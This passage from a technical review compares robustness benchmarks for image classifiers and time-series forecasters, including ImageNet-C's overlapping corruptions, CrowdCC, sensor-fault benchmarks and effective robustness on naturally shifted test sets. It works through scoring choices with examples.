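| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods reduced the error more on the overlapping group, by 10 to 22 points, than on the other seven corruptions, where it fell by 5 to 10 points. The standard model's higher starting error on the overlapping group left more room for improvement, but this does not explain the difference, since ANT removed about 26% of the starting error on that group and only 7% on the others.

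Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains directly to the imbalance, because the developers of AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment used ImageNet-C to judge their methods. This explanation is plausible, but the table is not enough to prove it. ANT trains on noise, so it would probably help most with noise whatever benchmark its developers had used.

The imbalance can affect which method ranks higher. ANT beats AugMix by 6 points on the overlapping group and loses to it by 3 points on the other seven corruptions, so ANT has the better average whenever the overlapping group has more than a third of the weight. In ImageNet-C the group has eight fifteenths of the weight, so ANT ranks higher. If the eight overlapping corruptions counted as one, AugMix would lead by about two points.

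Balance in this sense also involves a value judgement. Laugros and colleagues argue that robustness to several kinds of blur is worth no more than robustness to changes in lighting. This is a reasonable default for a general benchmark. But a camera on a fast-moving vehicle may produce motion blur far more often than bad exposure, so its operators would have good reason to give blur more weight.

### Corruptions that ImageNet-C misses

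A benchmark can also leave out an important kind of damage. A benchmark covers a corruption if every model that is robust to the benchmark as a whole is also robust to that corruption. To look for gaps, Laugros and colleagues programmed more corruptions, including rain, sheared images and a reduced number of pixel values, and calculated their overlap with each of the 15 in ImageNet-C. If a new corruption has an overlap of zero with all 15, the benchmark probably does not cover it.

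Two of the corruptions, border and obstruction, hide part of the picture. Border replaces the pixels around the edge with a single random value, in a band 10 to 45 pixels thick. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the thickest band hides about 64% of the picture. Obstruction places a plain square with sides of 50 to 120 pixels at a random position, which hides between 5% and 29% of an image that size.

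As the table shows, SIN+IN, ANT and DeepAugment all had higher errors on border and obstruction than the standard ResNet-50, which had no special training. DeepAugment had the lowest error of the five models on both groups of ImageNet-C corruptions and the highest on border and obstruction. AugMix had a slightly lower error than the standard model on border and the same error on obstruction. This may be because AugMix shifts and tilts its training images, which can leave blank strips along the edges.

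Four trained models are a small sample, but enough to disprove the general claim that robustness to ImageNet-C implies robustness to partly hidden objects. They also support the method, since the zero scores came from separate, smaller models trained on 100 classes.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found independent evidence of the same weakness using a different approach in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They used a neural network's internal features to measure how similar image alterations are, then chose new corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Models that had done well on ImageNet-C were less robust to the new corruptions. This approach takes much less computation because it doesn't require training a separate model for each corruption. But it measures similarity between the alterations, so a designer still has to check whether that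 similarity predicts robustness.

### Six categories and ImageNet-Syn2Nat

Laugros and colleagues suggested that designers could add a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there. This keeps the benchmark balanced and ensures each addition covers something new. But the result can depend on the order in which a designer considers the candidates. Suppose A overlaps with B and B overlaps with C, but A and C do not overlap. A designer who starts with B has to reject both A and C, while one who starts with A can also keep C.

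A second paper by the same three researchers, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), instead groups candidate corruptions into categories by their overlapping scores, so that corruptions in the same category overlap more with each other than with the rest. This produced six categories.

The next step was to find out which mixtures of corruptions best predict robustness to natural distribution shifts. The published code, bds-ailab's *common_corruption_benchmark*, generates many synthetic benchmarks, such as 1,000 with two corruptions from each of the six categories. It can then swap some corruptions for others so that the benchmarks represent the categories unevenly. The researchers measured the accuracy of several robust models and their ordinary counterparts on these benchmarks and on five natural test sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R,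 ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. They then calculated how closely robustness on each synthetic benchmark correlated with robustness on each natural test set.

They identified three properties that a designer should consider: how many categories the benchmark represents, how evenly it represents them, and how many corruptions it contains.

The number of categories matters because corruptions in different categories overlap less. If a benchmark leaves out one of the six categories, the corruptions from the other five may give little information about robustness to it.

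Balance matters for the same reason as in the example of the four blurs. The code measures it by the standard deviation of the number of corruptions per category. A benchmark with two corruptions from each of six categories has a standard deviation of zero. If it instead had four corruptions from each of two categories and one from each of the other four, it would still have 12 corruptions, but the standard deviation would be 1.4 and two thirds of the score would come from two categories.

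Size matters because corruptions in the same category are only partly interchangeable. A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much a few extra corruptions help. Assume that every pair of corruptions in a category has the same correlation r, and that robustness varies equally from model to model for each of them. The average score on k corruptions then has a correlation of

√( k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r) )

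with the average over a very large number of corruptions from that category. If r is 0.6, for example, this is 0.77 for one corruption, 0.87 for two and 0.93 for four. The second corruption therefore improves the estimate considerably, while later ones add less.

The three researchers used these findings to build ImageNet-Syn2Nat, a benchmark intended to predict how robust image classifiers will be outside the laboratory. They wanted scores on synthetic corruptions to match robustness to natural shifts more closely.

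It takes many models to show that one benchmark predicts natural robustness better than another, because correlations from small groups of models are imprecise. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.85. Testing both benchmarks on the same models gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them than that interval suggests, but a small difference could still be due to chance. If designers choose a mixture of corruptions because it does well on certain natural test sets, its correlation with those sets will tend to overstate how well it predicts natural robustness. A test set not used in the choice would give stronger evidence.

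Even a high correlation would not mean that protection against synthetic corruptions carries over in full to natural data. If three training methods improve accuracy on synthetic corruptions by 5, 10 and 20 points, and accuracy on natural data by 0.25, 0.5 and 1 point, the correlation is perfect, but only one twentieth of the gain carries over. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and often found that robustness to synthetic shifts transferred little or not at all to natural ones. A benchmark like ImageNet-Syn2Nat may therefore help to rank models, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much accuracy a model will gain on real data.

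### Weak points of the overlapping score

The overlapping score can be unstable when training on a corruption barely improves robustness to it. Suppose a standard model already has a ratio of 0.90 under c1, and training on c1 raises it only to 0.92. The denominator of one of the fractions is then 0.02. If retraining model 2 from a different random starting point changes its ratio under c1 by 0.01, that fraction changes by 0.5 and the overlapping score by 0.25. Mild corruptions, such as small changes in brightness, are the most likely to cause this problem. The close agreement between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 suggests that this instability did not distort the ImageNet-C results much, but repeated training runs would test this directly.

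Training also takes a lot of computation, because the tester needs one model per corruption, plus a standard model, for each network design. The analysis of ImageNet-C required 30 models and took two weeks on a single Nvidia V100, a processor common for such work at the time. At the same average speed, training 60 models would take about four weeks. This is manageable for a small network and 100 classes of images, but the large models that now learn from web images would need far more computation. Overlaps measured on small networks may not apply to those models, whose training images already include many of the corruptions. The code is still available, but its owner archived it in April 2026 and it relies on software versions from around 2021, so repeating the work may take some effort.

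The six categories also depend on the original list of candidates, because a clustering program can only group the corruptions it receives. Other kinds of damage could require a seventh. Even a familiar corruption may behave differently when a designer implements it another way. For example, *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) reports that its depth-aware corruptions expose different failures from the usual flat versions.

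### Why CrowdCC keeps overlapping corruptions

Designers sometimes choose to keep corruptions that overlap. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) measured the overlap between corruptions in a benchmark for models that count people in crowd photographs, and kept every corruption.

CrowdCC applies 23 corruptions at three severity levels to 2,432 test images from four datasets. It sorts the corruptions into six families by where the damage arises. The first four follow the path from the scene to the computer: the environment, the lens and camera movement, the sensor and exposure, and the encoding and transmission of the image. The other two cover distracting objects and people who are hidden or out of view. Seven of the corruptions can remove people from view, for example by cropping the picture, so Hasan and Peng adjusted the correct count for those images. Otherwise, a model could be penalized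 for not counting people who were no longer visible.

They tested 26 existing models. The basic score was the mean absolute error, which is the average number of people by which a model's count is wrong. For each corruption, they calculated the relative degradation:

100 × (corrupted error − clean error) / clean error

They averaged this over the three severity levels for every combination of model and dataset, which gave each corruption a list of 104 values. They then compared the lists for all 253 pairs of corruptions using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items and equals 1 when the order is identical.

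Lens flare and haze were the only pair to score above 0.90, at 0.944. Seven more pairs scored between 0.80 and 0.90, including vignetting (darkened corners) paired with cast shadows, at 0.890. The median was 0.659 for pairs in the same family and 0.506 for pairs in different families.

That gap is fairly narrow, probably because CrowdCC groups corruptions by physical cause, which need not match how models respond to them. Laugros and colleagues instead grouped corruptions by measured overlap, so those in different categories were bound to overlap less.

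The datasets may also have raised all of CrowdCC's correlations. Models make small errors on clean images from one dataset, ShanghaiTech B, so a modest increase in error there is a large percentage increase. One model's average error rose from 7.3 to 17.4 people (138%) on ShanghaiTech B, but from 57.2 to 74.8 (31%) on ShanghaiTech A. If most corruptions produce their highest percentages on the same dataset, their lists will be similar even when they rank the models differently. Calculating the correlations separately for each dataset would remove this effect.

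Hasan and Peng kept the correlated corruptions because similar scores can have different causes. Haze comes from the air between the camera and the crowd, while lens flare comes from light scattering inside the lens, so a lens hood might reduce flare but not haze. An engineer who saw only a combined score would not know which problem to fix.

Strongly correlated corruptions can also do different amounts of harm. On average, haze increased the counting error by 84% and lens flare by 66%. A designer who dropped lens flare could still rank the models in nearly the same order, but would have no estimate of how badly they count when there is flare. That estimate matters to anyone deciding whether a camera system is accurate enough at a stadium entrance that faces the sun.

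Overlap may also change when engineers store and process a model's numbers less precisely, as they often do to run it on small devices. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed the relative degradation by a median of only 0.04 percentage points, but converting to 8-bit integers changed it by 1.91 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The effect also varied by corruption, with a median change of 6.01 points for blur in distant parts of the scene and 3.86 points for haze. The analysis of the 253 pairs used only the 32-bit models, so a pair that looks redundant there may be less so in the 8-bit versions.

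CrowdCC's method measures overlap using existing models, so it avoids training a new one for each corruption, and it works with the models that engineers are choosing between. But a generally good model tends to do well on many corruptions, which can make unrelated corruptions look similar. The overlapping score avoids much of this problem because its models have the same design and differ only in the corruption they saw in training.

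The overlapping score is the better guide for a general benchmark that compares training methods by a single number, because it shows which corruptions count several times and which kinds of damage are missing. Engineers testing a particular camera system should keep every corruption they expect it to encounter, even if two of them affect the ranking of models in almost the same way.

A tester who needs both can report the result for each corruption separately and calculate the overall score by averaging within each category and then across categories. Suppose a model is 60% accurate on each of four blurs and 80% accurate under changed brightness. The ordinary average is 64%. Averaging the blurs first gives blur and brightness equal weight and raises the score to 70%.

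## Time-series tests with simulated faults and noise

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as hourly temperature readings. Many time-series models are forecasters, which use a stretch of past readings (the history) to predict a fixed number of future ones (the horizon).

Testing forecasters differs from testing image classifiers in several ways. The order of values matters, since 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1 have the same average and spread but suggest different next values. Channels are linked, so if a pump speeds up and the flow stays the same, something is wrong even though each reading looks normal by itself. Faults also persist, so a stuck sensor can corrupt every input history for days, whereas blur in one photograph doesn't affect the next.

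A forecast is rarely exactly right, so testers measure the size of the error instead of accuracy. They usually use the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. Testers generally standardize each channel first by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. On that scale, always predicting the average gives an MSE of about 1, but the MSE has no upper limit.

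The right forecast can also be unclear. If a temperature reading jumps by five degrees, the sensor may have failed, or the room may have warmed up. Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025), in *Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, point out that some unusual events should change the forecast and others should not, and that standard models often fail to distinguish them. Most forecasting benchmarks avoid the problem by corrupting only the history and comparing the forecast with what followed in the original recording, so the right response is always to ignore the fault.

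If the future values contain noise too, a forecaster's error depends heavily on whether it is measured against the noisy values or the true signal. *SynTSBench* (2025), which tests twelve forecasters on artificial signals, measures both. At its strongest noise setting, −10 dB, the noise is ten times as powerful as the signal. If the signal has a variance of 1, even a forecaster that predicts the true signal perfectly has an MSE of 10 against the noisy values.

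### Seven common faults

The table shows what seven faults can do to a sensor whose correct readings are 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 5, 6, 5.

| Fault | What happens | Recorded values |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | Readings move by a fixed amount for a while | 4, 5, 9, 8, 7, 5, 6, 5 |
| Spike | An error builds up and dies away | 4, 5, 8, 10, 6, 5, 6, 5 |
| Impulse | A single reading is wrong | 4, 5, 6, 12, 4, 5, 6, 5 |
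| Missing values | Readings are lost | 4, 5, –, –, –, 5, 6, 5 |
| Drift | An error keeps growing | 4, 5.5, 7, 6.5, 6, 7.5, 9, 8.5 |
| Frozen sensor | One value repeats | 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 |
| Delay | Readings arrive two steps late | 6, 5, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 5 |

Impulses are easy to see, but a delay shows up only when the series is compared with the clock or another channel, because each value is ordinary on its own. Missing values can also look just like a frozen sensor if software fills the gap by repeating the last reading.

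### Clean error, degradation and fault-time error

A forecaster's clean error is its error on unaltered histories, and its fault-time error is its error on histories that contain a fault. Degradation is a comparison of the two, usually fault-time error divided by clean error.

Suppose the last four readings are 10, 12, 14 and 16, and the next will be 17. Model A adds the latest change, 2, to the last reading and predicts 18. Model B averages the four readings and predicts 13. Their squared errors are 1 and 16. Now suppose a fault changes the last reading from 16 to 12. The latest change is now −2, so model A predicts 10, while model B predicts 12. Their squared errors are now 49 and 25, so model A, which had the lower error on clean data, has the higher error under the fault.

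A milder fault, which changes the last reading to 14, gives a different result:

| Squared error | No fault | Milder fault | Stronger fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 9 | 49 |
| Model B | 16 | 20.25 | 25 |

Under the milder fault, model A's error grows ninefold and model B's by only about a quarter, yet model A is still more accurate. An engineer who compared only clean error would choose A for both faults, although B is more accurate under the more severe one. Comparing only degradation would lead to B, which is the wrong choice for the milder fault.

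Which model is better also depends on how often faults occur. If the stronger fault affects a share p of forecasts, the average squared error is 1 + 48p for model A and 16 + 9p for model B. Model A has the lower error unless the fault affects more than about 38% of forecasts.

### Combining ten disturbances into one score

*Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) tested nine forecasting models on six datasets from electricity and water systems. The models predicted 30 readings from the previous 90. The ten disturbances, applied to a tenth of the sensors, included frozen sensors, fading signals, outliers, gaps and changes in sampling rate. The paper uses "drift" to mean a constant offset, which is closer to the level shift in the table above.

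Each disturbance has a severity from 0 to 1, which the researchers raised in steps of 0.01. They calculated the score for one disturbance, R_d, and then the overall score, R:

- R_d = average of (clean error / disturbed error) over all histories and severities
- R = R_1 × R_2 × … × R_10

A robustness score of 1 means that the disturbances did no harm, and lower scores mean more harm. DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, had the lowest MSE on clean data (0.259) but also the lowest robustness score (0.275). The LSTM, a recurrent network, had an MSE of 0.502 on clean data and the highest robustness score (0.641). Recurrent networks read the history one step at a time and keep a running summary. Windmann and colleagues suggest that this gives recent readings more weight, so earlier disturbances do less damage.

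Because the scores are multiplied, one complete failure reduces the overall score to zero, but the product doesn't show how smaller losses are distributed. Ten scores of 0.95 give the same product, about 0.60, as nine perfect scores and one of 0.60.

The overall score also doesn't show which model is more accurate during a fault. If each model's losses were spread evenly over the ten disturbances, DLinear's error would rise by about 14% under each, to roughly 0.29, and the LSTM's by about 5%, to roughly 0.52, so DLinear would still be much more accurate. The LSTM would be clearly more accurate only if most of DLinear's losses came from a single disturbance. These are rough estimates from averages over six very different datasets, but they show why a low robustness score is not enough reason to reject the more accurate model. Missing data did the most harm overall, and recurrent networks were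 more robust to it than most models.

### Faults kept apart in time

*Local Geometry Attention for Time Series Forecasting Under Realistic Corruptions* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduced TSRBench, which has six corruption types at five severity levels: level shifts, spikes, impulses, missing values, Gaussian noise, and a combination of the first three. If two faults occur at once, a tester can't easily tell which one caused the error. TSRBench avoids this by placing faults at different times. It places level shifts first, then fits spikes, impulses and missing values into the stretches that are still free. Gaussian noise affects every reading.

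The settings listed in the code's documentation, dongbeank's *TSRBench*, produce about 20 level shifts in a series of 10,000 readings at level 1, averaging six readings each, and about 80 at level 5, averaging 15 readings each. The share of affected readings therefore rises from about 1% to 12%. The standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.1 to 0.8 times that of the channel.

The program sets the size of shifts, spikes and impulses using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, large values. For each channel, it estimates a threshold that a reading should exceed only once in 625 times at level 1, or once in 10,000 at level 5. A channel that often swings widely therefore gets larger faults than a steady one. Moving up a level may increase only some properties of a fault. From level 1 to level 2, shifts become longer and more frequent but no larger, while from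 level 2 to level 3 they become longer and larger but no more frequent.

Kim and colleagues also designed a forecaster that adapts to the local shape of a series, and found that it degraded less on TSRBench than a linear model and a Transformer did. They built both the forecaster and the benchmark, so results from another group would be stronger evidence.

Robustness to two corruptions can overlap even if the corruptions never occur at the same time. For example, a filter that replaces each reading with the median of that reading and its two neighbours turns the impulse 5, 5, 12, 5, 5 into a row of fives and shrinks the spike 5, 7, 12, 7, 5 to 5, 7, 7, 7, 5. It leaves the level shift 5, 5, 12, 12, 12 unchanged. A forecaster that learned this filter would improve on both impulses and spikes, so an average over the two would count one skill twice. Testers could check for this with the overlapping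 score, after adapting it from accuracy to forecasting error.

### Which faults do the most harm

SensorFault-Bench, released in May 2026, reports clean error, degradation and fault-time error separately. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested seven forecasters on four sets of hourly recordings, giving each model 96 hours of history. The models predicted one quantity six hours ahead for air quality in Beijing and for a wind turbine. They predicted every channel 96 hours ahead for an electricity transformer and for traffic on Bay Area freeways, including 862 channels for traffic.

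The benchmark has eight faults in three classes:

- **Value faults** are drift, weakened signals, noise and spikes.
- **Timing faults** stretch or compress part of the history.
- **Availability faults** are stuck sensors and missing data.

At full severity, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the standardized scale, the spikes reach 7.5 and a gap removes half of the history. Most of the faults affect up to half of the eligible channels. The researchers drew severities evenly between 0 and 1 and averaged the errors for each fault p:

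- degradation under fault p = MSE_p / MSE_clean
- worst-case degradation = the largest of the eight degradations
- worst-case fault-time error = the largest of the eight values of MSE_p

On the transformer data, PatchTST, a Transformer that processes the history in short pieces, had the lowest clean error. The GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM, had the lowest worst-case degradation, and DLinear had the lowest worst-case fault-time error. On the turbine data, DLinear and one other model had slightly lower clean error than the GRU, but the GRU did best on the other two measures.

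As with accuracy ratios, a weak model can have a good degradation score. A simple forecaster that repeats the previous day's readings had an error of 1.270 on the clean traffic data, nearly three times PatchTST's 0.453, but the worst fault raised it by only 21%, to 1.537.

The most harmful fault depends on what the model has to predict. Value faults, especially noise, did the most damage on the air and turbine data, while availability faults generally did the most on the transformer and traffic data. When the models forecast only the transformer's oil temperature instead of all seven channels, with the same recordings, faults and horizon, the most harmful class changed from availability to value faults for all seven forecasters.

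Methods that reduce error on clean data can increase it during faults. Reversible instance normalization rescales each history by its own average and spread before making a forecast. On average across four model designs, it lowered clean MSE on the traffic data by 0.063 but raised worst-case MSE during faults by 0.071. The increase is probably because a long gap or a stuck sensor distorts the average and spread it uses. Training on a separate set of simulated faults reduced degradation on the traffic data, but not consistently on the air and turbine data.

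### Faults that grow, spread and change the pattern

Most of these faults have a simple shape, and the programs place them largely at random. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) instead simulates events with an onset, a peak and a decay, such as an error of 0, 2, 6, 3, 1, 0. Its program places each event at the readings the forecast is likely to depend on most. It selects changes in the pattern, peaks and valleys of a cycle, large fluctuations, and readings whose removal most alters another model's forecast.

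They tested 21 forecasters on six datasets, with five levels of difficulty and four kinds of fault:

| Fault | What happens to the history | Median rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | One channel shows a brief event with distorted timing | 3.7% |
| Dependency fracture | Linked channels respond to an event with the wrong delay, strength or direction | 0.1% |
| Regime transition | The trend and cycle change, and readings go missing near the change | about 18,000% |
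| Cascading failure | One sensor's error spreads to other channels, which then lose readings | about 1,400% |

Under the first two faults, the forecasting models ranked in almost the same order as on clean data, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.95. Under the other two, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.06, so clean error barely predicted which model would do best.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasters tend to be less robust. The correlation between their rankings for clean accuracy and overall robustness was −0.54. But their robustness ranking uses relative degradation, which favours models with a high clean error. For example, a naive forecaster that repeats the last reading ranked last of the 21 models on clean error but fourth on robustness, even though only three models had a higher average error during faults. Ranking all 21 by their published average error during faults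 instead gives a correlation of about 0.05 with the clean ranking. The results therefore show that clean error is a poor predictor of accuracy under these faults, but they don't show that accurate models generally do worse.

The simulated regime transitions and cascades are also extreme. At the highest difficulty, the naive forecaster had an average MSE of 283.6 over the four faults. If the data are standardized, as is usual for these datasets, the last readings in the history were typically about 17 standard deviations from the values that followed. Any model that relies on recent readings will fail such a test. In a regime transition, a model arguably should rely on them, because a real change in trend would continue, but TS-Fault scores the forecast against the original recording, which doesn't contain the change.

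Large pretrained forecasters had the highest fault-time errors. Google's TimesFM had the second-lowest clean MSE, 0.516, but an average fault-time MSE of 162.7. The LSTM's and GRU's errors rose only slightly, from 0.73 and 0.68 on clean data to 0.78 each during faults. These networks limit their internal signals to a fixed range, which probably prevents an extreme reading from producing an extreme forecast. But their errors were not far below the MSE of about 1 from always predicting the average, so they may be robust partly because they make little use of past readings.

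Recurrent networks also did well in the 2025 framework and on parts of SensorFault-Bench, so this finding does not depend on one way of simulating faults. But all three studies included the same electrical transformer recordings, so they are not fully independent.

### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

When a model classifies a time series instead of forecasting it, testers can again use accuracy and the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. A common test is to drop channels, such as the ECG leads and brain-signal channels described earlier. Dix, Manca and colleagues (2023) gradually degraded industrial data before classifying it, and Windmann and colleagues cite their study as a template for SensorFault-Bench. Gradual tests show where a model starts to fail. If a tester drops 10%, 20% and 30% of readings, a model that scores 90%, 80% and 70% has the same average accuracy as one that scores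 95%, 95% and 50%, but the second model's accuracy falls sharply between 20% and 30%.

Swapping readings or whole segments tests whether a classifier uses their order. A swap leaves the average and spread of the series unchanged, so a classifier that gives the same labels afterwards may be relying on those statistics alone. The tester must check that the swap has not changed the correct label.

Anomaly detectors look for stretches of data that indicate a problem. Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations*, test them with simulated sensor dropout, drift, noise and shifted time windows. They score whole events instead of individual readings, and also consider how early a detector raises the alarm. Scoring by event and scoring by reading can give very different results. If a recording contains one fault that lasts 90 readings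 and nine that last one reading each, a detector that finds only the long fault catches 91% of the faulty readings but only one of the ten events.

Responses to simulated faults are harder to score for detectors than for forecasting models, because the correct response depends on what the detector is meant to find. When a sensor drifts, a detector for failing sensors should raise an alarm, but a detector for failing pumps should ignore the drift.

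### Checking simulated faults against recorded ones

Researchers have done little to check whether forecasters rank in the same order under simulated faults as under real ones. For SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues chose fault types that appear in published studies of sensor failures, which also informed some of the fault strengths. But they set the final strengths to make datasets comparable, not to match how often or how badly sensors fail in practice. They advise users to validate the results on faults recorded in their own systems. Zhao and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they constructed their faults rather than taking them from incident logs.

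TSRBench's calibration relies on the extremes in each channel's past data, which show how large the readings usually get but not how wrong a broken sensor can be. A loose cable may produce a reading of zero or the sensor's maximum value, even on a channel that is normally steady.

*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) points out that simulated faults still have an advantage, because their strength can be adjusted. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with real data from particular batches, machines or operating conditions, and simulating faults when near-failure examples are scarce.

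A direct check would be to run the same forecasters on simulated and recorded faults and compare the rankings. This would require the true readings during each recorded fault, for example from a second sensor beside the broken one. It would also require more forecasters than the seven in SensorFault-Bench, because with so few, a rank correlation below about 0.79 is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

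## Tests on naturally shifted images

Simulated changes are easier to compare with real ones for images than for sensor readings, because several test sets consist of unaltered pictures that differ from ImageNet in known ways. These sets take more work to build than corruption benchmarks, since people have to find and label every picture, whereas a program can corrupt images that already have labels.

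### Where the images come from

| Test set | Images | Main difference from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's procedure | Small, unintended differences in selection |
| ObjectNet | Objects photographed at random rotations, against varied backgrounds | Orientation, background and viewpoint |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Difficulty for that kind of model |
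| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | Artistic style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Hand-drawn sketches | Drawing instead of photography |

ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, and ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have 200 each, so testers compare a model's accuracy on each set with its clean accuracy on the same classes. Because wrong labels could also lower a model's score, Taori and colleagues chose test sets whose labels people had thoroughly checked. People are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original ImageNet, so bad labels or unrecognizable pictures don't fully explain models' lower accuracy there.

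WILDS is a collection of datasets from practical uses of machine learning. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe three of its image tests:

- **FMoW-WILDS** uses satellite images. Models train on images from 2002 to 2013 and are scored on images from 2016 to 2018, in whichever region of the world they do worst.
- **iWildCam-WILDS** uses animal photographs from automatic cameras. The test cameras are not in the training data, and differ in angle, lighting and background.
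- **Camelyon17-WILDS** asks whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. The test samples come from a hospital that is not in the training data, with its own staining and imaging methods.

Natural images include changes that nobody thought to simulate. A programmer can imitate blur or fog, but may not know how one hospital's slides differ from another's. Accuracy on a new hospital's slides is also a more direct estimate of how well the model would work there than accuracy under simulated blur.

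Natural images rarely show why a model failed. Laugros and colleagues note that natural shifts generally change many things at once, such as background, resolution and viewpoint. If a model recognizes 90% of the chairs in ImageNet and 60% of those in ObjectNet, a tester cannot tell from the two scores how much of the drop comes from rotation and how much from the background. The model might even recognize an overturned chair and a chair on a bed, but fail on an overturned chair on a bed. Some datasets make the causes easier to separate. SVSF, a set of shop-front photographs, varies the camera, the year and the country, so a tester can examine the effect of each separately.

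### The selection effect in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, selected from a larger set of labelled images downloaded from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites. This selection guarantees that network a low score on ImageNet-A, so the score does not measure how often it fails on ordinary web photographs.

The selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each classify 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, with 120 errors in common. If a tester keeps only the 200 photographs that model A got wrong, model A scores 0% and model B scores 40%, although they are equally accurate on the full thousand. Keeping the 200 that model B got wrong would reverse the scores.

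Taori and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in real models. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5% for 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Above that point, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Newer models closed the gap quickly, while progress was slow on test sets without this selection. Scores also rose quickly on Swag, a language test whose designers also filtered out questions that existing models could answer. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and a new model, BERT, scored 86% two months later. ImageNet-A is useful for finding pictures that confused one generation of models, but it is a poor measure of how often models fail.

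### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ImageNet is usually more accurate on ImageNetV2 too, so a higher score on ImageNetV2 doesn't prove that a training method made the model more robust. Taori and colleagues separate the two with a measure called effective robustness. They plot clean accuracy against shifted accuracy for ordinary models, fit a line, and measure how far another model lies above it:

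ρ = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. The line is straight only after converting accuracies to log-odds:

log[ β(x) / (1 − β(x)) ] = a · log[ x / (1 − x) ] + b

The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. This makes sense because going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% reduces it by only 2%.

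Suppose the fitted line predicts 69% for a model with a clean accuracy of 80%, and 58% for one with 70%:

| | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 69% | 69% | 0 points |
| Model B | 70% | 63% | 58% | +5 points |

Model B is more robust than its clean accuracy predicts, but model A is more accurate on both sets. If model B is a version of model A that developers retrained to be more robust, the retraining lowered accuracy on shifted images from 69% to 63%. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness, which here is −6 points. A useful method has to improve both relative robustness and the amount by which shifted accuracy exceeds what clean accuracy predicts.

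Some methods improve effective robustness but not relative robustness. ImageNet-Vid-Robust tests models on video frames and counts a model as correct on a frame only if it is also correct on up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. On this test, ResNet-50 networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

### Whether simulated corruptions predict natural robustness

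Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 with protections such as training on corrupted or adversarial images, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. The 213 test conditions included 38 types of corruption and four attacks. The table gives the correlation between robustness to these synthetic changes and effective robustness on four natural test sets. The last two test sets use single video frames.

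| | Corruptions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (YouTube) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Corruption scores barely predicted effective robustness on ObjectNet but predicted it moderately well on video frames. One reason may be that video often contains blur and compression. For example, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the YouTube frames by 6.3 points.

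No single corruption consistently predicted natural robustness. Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most, but training on them gave models no substantial effective robustness on new datasets. Laugros and colleagues report much higher correlations, averaging about 0.75 for balanced sets of corruptions, but they compared drops in accuracy without subtracting the drop predicted from clean accuracy.

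More training data helped only slightly, and not always. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where an ordinary model would have lost 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted. According to Taori and colleagues, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a separate study of 40 models, reached similar conclusions overall.

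ImageNet-R is an exception. On it, a network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of +11.2 points, and one trained on adversarial images reached +22.7. Training on simulated changes can evidently help with paintings and sculptures even though it does little for new photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), who introduced ImageNet-R in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, concluded that a single number cannot describe robustness.

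### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues tested how widely the relation between clean and shifted accuracy holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. They call the training source "in-distribution" and the new source "out-of-distribution". They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that clean accuracy explains on a stretched scale much like log-odds:

| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
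|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy | 0.997 |
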